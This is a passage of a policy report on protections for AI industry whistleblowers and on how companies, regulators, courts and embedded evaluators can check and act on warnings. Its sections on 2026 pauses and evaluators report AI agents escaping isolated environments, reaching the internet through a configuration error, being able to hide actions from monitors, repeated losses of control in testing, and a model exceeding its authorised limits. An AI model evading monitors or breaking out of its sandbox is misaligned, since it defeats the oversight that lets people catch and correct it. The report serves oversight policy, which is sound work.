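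Insiders can report to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose AI, through an online tool launched in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool is open to people with a professional connection to the AI provider, who can attach documents, remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Koivula and Koch nevertheless expect national authorities to offer the strongest legal protection.

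European law also treats irreversible harm as a possible reason to go public. The Directive's chapter on *Public Disclosures* protects people who skip the official channels if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as "a risk of irreversible damage". Anyone relying on this would be wise to explain who could repair the damage, at what cost and how soon, because a court may ask why official channels were not enough.

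### The American federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, or security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. It would not pay rewards.

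Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

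The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Backing from both parties improves the bill's chances, but passing a new one would still take months, which is too long for an employee with an urgent warning.

The table compares the laws and the bill as they stood in early December 2026.

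| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | In force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | In force; AI provisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | In force |
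| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a work-related connection, and some people close to them | No | In force; cover for the AI Act due from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond to a specific danger | Bill pending on 5 November 2026 |

### Agreements not to criticise a company

A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts. OpenAI's exit terms, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, prohibited disparagement.

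SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing any contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a qualifying concern to the listed recipients. It does not bar a contract that stops the same employee from criticising the company in a newspaper. Under the EU Directive, no agreement can waive the rights it grants, including the limited right to go public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities law violations to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. An insider who believes a company has misled investors about the safety of its models may therefore have a protected way to report it, even if the models are legal.

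### Choosing a recipient when time is short

Telling a manager is usually fastest, but the insider should put the report in writing, even if they talk first, to establish the date. The report should also say when the insider needs an answer. If a company plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, a promise to discuss the matter next week has the same effect as a refusal.

The board can overrule managers, but it may hear about a problem late. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal process for reporting, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers have to share the reports with directors and senior officers only once a quarter, so a report that just misses one briefing could wait almost three months. In an emergency, it makes sense to ask for an immediate briefing or write to a director. The developer does not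 have to share a report with a director or officer whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

A regulator is the better choice if managers already know about the danger and have decided to go ahead. California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, and employees in the state can go to the Attorney General without reporting internally first. The EU lets people use internal and external channels at the same time. Someone reporting to a regulator should ask for something it has the power to do, such as requesting a particular document.

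Legislators can hold hearings and attract attention, but the protection for someone who contacts them is less certain. SB 53 does not list state legislators among the recipients of protected reports, and LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Reporting to the Attorney General, who may pass reports on to the legislature, takes longer but avoids this uncertainty. California's general whistleblower law also protects testimony to public bodies about suspected violations.

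Journalists can inform the public and several governments at once, and publicity helped end OpenAI's exit terms within about a week. But going to the press is the least protected way to raise a warning. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

In Europe, people who go public are usually protected only if they have first given the authorities time to act. A company has up to three months to respond to an internal report, and an authority has up to three months to respond to an external one, or six in exceptional cases. Suppose the harm will become irreversible in four months and the remedy takes two, leaving the insider two months to persuade someone to act. Reporting internally and then externally could take six months, and going straight to the authority could take three. To give a protected public warning in time, the insider would have to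 rely on an exception. One covers imminent danger. Another covers people with reasonable grounds to fear that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation, or that the authority is colluding with the company.

### What companies promise their staff

In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report problems, including anonymously through a hotline, and prohibits retaliation. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the official responsible for it. Anthropic also promised that its non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns in public, which goes further than SB 53. OpenAI's policy covered a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's, which dealt specifically with the company's safety commitments.

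A company can revise a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53's legal duty to provide an anonymous channel is harder to abandon, but the law requires only a "reasonable" process and does not define the word. LawAI warns that staff may not trust a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a report.

A written policy can't show whether people would use it. Directors could ask how many reports the company received, how long each took to resolve and whether the people who made them still work there. They could also use an anonymous survey to ask staff whether they would report a serious danger internally.

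### Anonymity and retaliation

An anonymous whistleblower hides their identity from everyone, including the recipient, while a confidential whistleblower reveals it to the recipient, who promises to keep it secret. Knowing who the whistleblower is makes it easier for an official to judge what that person could have seen. When a report is anonymous, the AI Office's secure inbox partly makes up for the missing name by letting officials ask the whistleblower questions.

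Anonymity is hard to keep when few people know the facts. If only eight employees have read a test report, an accurate description of it narrows the search to those eight. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an internal reporter, and that restricting the channel to covered employees makes identification easier. An insider can leave out details that only one person would know, but this makes the warning harder to check.

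Only four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied are known to have sought anonymity. The low number partly reflects the sample, since anonymous people seldom become famous. Some people also choose to be named because it makes retaliation more visible. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified and went to prison for leaking classified information. Insiders who work on government projects are particularly exposed to that danger, and ordinary employment protections would not remove it.

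Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent but helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. The ranges allow for cases in which Beri and Baker could not find the answer, but not for chance. With only 30 cases, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent even if the sample were representative. The bias towards famous cases could make the figure too high or too low, because a dismissal makes a story more newsworthy, while people silenced by retaliation never appear on the lists.

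Beri and Baker recommend protection against retaliation, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are unsure, and a share of any penalty as a reward. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent, and Beri and Baker think AI employees may need more because they give up such lucrative careers. Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. An AI office could face the same problem on a smaller scale, and an urgent warning might wait behind hundreds of weak ones unless the office had enough staff to sort them quickly.

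### What to leave out

Some details would be dangerous to disclose. An employee who finds that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen can report when the test took place and how serious the result was without naming the pathogen or repeating the prompts. A qualified official can ask for the rest through a secure channel. If the danger is an unfixed security flaw, the organisation at risk needs the technical details immediately, but the public should not get them until the flaw is fixed.

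Trade secrets can raise a similar problem. If a researcher published a new training method to prove that it produces dangerous models, every other developer could use it, and nobody could reverse the disclosure. The EU Directive protects the disclosure of trade secrets only when it is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. An insider can often meet that standard by describing what the model did without revealing how the company built it.

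Confidentiality also protects people who are wrongly accused. A colleague who seems to have hidden a test result may have sent it to a different team, and a public accusation could ruin that person's career before anyone discovers the mistake. The EU Directive therefore requires internal channels to protect the identities of both the accused and the reporter.

A confidential report is easy to ignore because nobody outside knows it exists. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. From 1 January 2027, however, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed.

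## What those who receive a warning can do

A warning prevents harm only if someone who receives it can check whether it is true and, if it is, stop the activity, and few recipients can do both. A journalist can publish a warning about a training run but cannot inspect or halt the run. A company's board can halt the run the same day but may know only what managers choose to tell it.

### From receiving a warning to answering it

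Whoever receives a warning of serious harm should take five steps:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Have someone with independent access verify the claim.
3. Hold the risky activity during the check.
4. Decide whether to stop, change or resume it.
5. Report the decision, with reasons, to the person who gave the warning.

Evidence can disappear by accident, as when a company deletes old logs to save space, or be destroyed deliberately. In autumn 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded large quantities of documents about their client Enron as an investigation approached. With AI, the evidence may include the model itself. An investigator needs the exact version that misbehaved, but that version may still be dangerous, so the company has to store it securely instead of deleting it. A regulator's first letter should list the logs, test results and model versions that the company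 must keep.

Verification is weak when the people checking rely on the company for their facts. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that it made them.

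Pausing a project as soon as a warning arrives gives the company time to check whether the warning is true. Suppose the point of no return is 20 days away, checking the warning takes 14 days, and shutting the project down takes another 10. If work continues during the check, the shutdown comes four days too late, even though the warning was true and everyone acted on it. If the company pauses the work from the first day, it can take as long as it needs to check.

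The main drawback of holding projects is that false alarms delay safe ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI projects, insiders gave 110 warnings, of which 12 were correct. Holding each project for two weeks would delay the 98 safe ones by a total of 1,372 days, or about 114 days for every dangerous project caught. That much delay is justified to prevent an epidemic, but not to catch a chatbot that flatters its users.

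OpenAI adopted a strict version of this step in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when an AI agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But it applies to alerts from the monitoring system, and an employee who raises the same concern by email may wait much longer.

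The decision whether to stop or resume work can go wrong if the person making it has the most to lose from stopping, or if nobody has said beforehand which results would justify resuming. Reporting back to the insider lets them catch mistakes, such as a check on the wrong version of the model. An insider who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that the recipient ignored the warning, and go to the press.

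### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The temperature was forecast to fall well below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the joints between sections of each booster would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The seals had been at about 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, and the engineers advised against launching below that temperature.

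NASA officials challenged the evidence during a conference call, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour the company withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The participants had the records they needed to check the warning, but they concentrated on the flights with damaged seals. One of those flights had taken place in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster compared all the flights and found that heat had damaged seals on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. NASA could also have delayed the launch until the weather was warmer. Instead,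 the engineers had to prove that a launch would be unsafe, although NASA normally expected its contractors to show that a launch would be safe. The most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the objection.

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues use *Challenger* to argue that disasters often follow from dangers that some people in an organisation already knew about. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the "normalization of deviance" at NASA. Damage to the seals first appeared in 1981, and people gradually accepted it because the shuttles kept coming home safely. AI companies could make the same mistake if their staff see repeated losses of control end without disaster and come to treat them as routine. California alleges that OpenAI told the state's Attorney General it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times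 during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The *Challenger* launch differs from AI development in several ways. A shuttle launch has a known time and needs particular people's approval, but an AI company trains, tests and uses its models at overlapping times, so there may be no single approval to withhold. Thiokol's engineers had records from 24 flights and a physical explanation of how the seals would fail, whereas someone who fears a loss of control has no earlier cases to count. A short delay would not have given a competitor an advantage, because none was waiting to launch in *Challenger*'s place. NASA was also able to redesign the boosters and fly again in 1988, but if an AI system caused an irreversible catastrophe, the lessons might come too late to be useful.

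Kroll and colleagues would object to part of this comparison, because they reject the idea of risk from hypothetical future AI as a disaster in itself. They think it distracts from the organisations and working conditions that produce accidents. But their advice would help with either kind of danger. They recommend senior safety posts, careful reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", their term for the habitual critics whom a company in a hurry tends to ignore.

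### What companies stopped in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed this work piece by piece and restarted what it considered secure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

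OpenAI reported that these measures caused great cost and delay. It estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so it was changing its rules for when a model is too dangerous while it decided what to restart.

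The August safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services let agents escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. But OpenAI found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

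OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It published its explanation on 23 October, so outsiders could not assess its reasons for restarting until three weeks after training resumed. The pause was still worthwhile because it produced information that a company could act on.

According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but the company can still use it internally. Anyone who had warned about the model would need to ask what work it was still doing and who was monitoring it.

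In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported a partial pause, in which it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had previously contained a broader promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the February 2026 version, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has shown that it can stop some work without such a promise, but an employee who wants it to stop can no longer cite a rule that requires it to.

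### What governments can order

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the governments considered here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

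A recall can remove a model from the European market but cannot retrieve copies of published weights. The act also generally does not cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's power to withdraw products would therefore have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from an internal research model.

California relies more on disclosure. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require an audit. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the act does not explicitly authorize anyone to halt a training run. An annual audit could reveal that a company runs tests without monitors, but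 it would miss a danger that arose and became permanent between audits.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits the companies that signed it to using independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so officials cannot use it to force a company to stop anything. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let the companies keep policing themselves.

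Several proposals before Congress would let federal officials order a halt or would impose one by law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes four:

| Proposal | What it would stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a frontier model, by order of the Commerce Secretary | When the activity poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
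| AI Kill Switch Act | AI systems, by order of the Homeland Security Secretary | When they cause certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Release of superintelligence, and advanced AI development | Development would resume once a federal safety agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Models capable of designing better models themselves | Until federal safeguards are in place |

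When an official can issue an order matters more than how severe the order is. The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official act when a system causes a catastrophe, which could limit the damage but might be too late to prevent irreversible harm. The FRONTIER Act would allow action beforehand, but only if the Secretary found that the catastrophe was imminent. If a company is about to lose control of a model's weights, the disaster those weights make possible may still be years away, and lawyers could argue for months about whether it is imminent. The FRONTIER Act would work better against irreversible harm if it also allowed action when the ability to prevent that harm was about to be lost.

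A Republican president can veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so dozens of Republicans would have to join them. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. A new group of House members from both parties plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The group can help Congress find out what happened, but it cannot order a company to stop.

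### What a court can order

A court can verify a warning by compelling a company to hand over documents and hearing experts from both sides, and it can then forbid the activity. It can also order a temporary halt before trial in urgent cases, and judges take seriously the argument that a loss would be irreparable. But someone has to bring a case first, and the judge needs evidence that the companies usually hold.

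In two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026, four non-profits ask a court to use this power to block five companies from developing AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes their claim that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". The non-profits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which fits awkwardly with a case about a catastrophe that has not happened, because it requires private plaintiffs to show that they have themselves lost money or property.

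The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not have to meet it. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance through unsafe testing. OpenAI replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

California is seeking injunctions, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, though the state may argue that there were many more violations. An injunction that set conditions for future tests would matter much more. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is fast for a lawsuit of this size but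 could be too late if a danger became permanent within weeks.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could verify a warning much faster than a court could. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that such evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack, because that danger arose much earlier in development.

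In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

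Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, runs a joint business group with the company. An evaluator that might lose a much larger contract has a reason to soften its conclusions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such commercial ties.

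OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine the people who control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests in a six-week pilot (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

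Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

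The restrictions on conversation matter most to someone with a warning. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee who distrusts the company's managers cannot use these evaluators as a confidential channel. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees may also hesitate because two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say they lost their jobs over their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

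Critics also doubt that an evaluator can be independent of a company that controls its access. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack, objected on LessWrong that OpenAI could redact the text and refuse future access if it disliked the findings. Public objections to redactions reduce this problem because they tell readers that something is missing. The published terms cover access and publication but do not give evaluators the power to stop a training run. An evaluator who found an urgent danger would still have to persuade the company or a government to act.

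### Whether the pauses show that correction works

The pauses of 2026 are evidence that AI companies can correct themselves, and they show that commercial pressure does not make pausing impossible. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models, found flaws it had not known about and fixed them.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided when each of these pauses began, what it covered and when it ended. The July attack was already public when OpenAI began its longest pause, and customers, legislators and investors were watching. We can infer little from these cases about what a company would do if the evidence came from one employee, the managers disagreed with it, and nobody outside the company knew. An insider's warning matters most in that situation, and the present arrangements are weakest there.

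Stronger evidence would come from a company that stopped work because of a disputed warning even though it expected to lose its lead, or from an outsider who stopped a company over its objections. Officials can prepare before such a case arises by asking each company who has the authority to pause a training run on a weekend, whether that person has ever used it, and who outside the company would check the evidence before work resumed.

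### What a pause does for rivals

Companies often object that if they pause, a rival who may be less careful will take the lead. If so, a company that stops for safety may lose its influence over how others behave without making the world safer. Anthropic's change of policy in February reflects this concern, and the company has a point, because a pledge to stop alone could put whoever takes safety most seriously at a disadvantage.

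The objection is stronger the longer the pause lasts and the closer the rivals are. If rivals continue at the same speed, an 11-day pause uses up about a tenth of a four-month lead but most of a two-week lead. The objection also depends on the pausing company being safer than its rivals, which every company has a motive to believe about itself. Rivals may also have reasons to pause, since several had similar incidents during 2026.

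The objection that a company would lose its lead by acting on a warning does not apply to every step. Preserving logs, giving an evaluator access or answering an employee reduces that lead very little. Even a pause can be limited to one training run while the rest of the company keeps working, if the danger is confined to that run.

The objection is strongest against a pause of many months, which one company is unlikely to sustain while others catch up. The leaders of several AI companies have said they would support an industry-wide slowdown, which would remove much of the disadvantage. But each company would need to know that the others had stopped, and a promise between competitors does not give them the right to inspect each other's computers. An agreement among companies in one country would also leave foreign rivals free to continue. For a long pause, the most important recipient of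 a warning is therefore a government that can bind all the companies in its jurisdiction and negotiate with the governments that control the rest.
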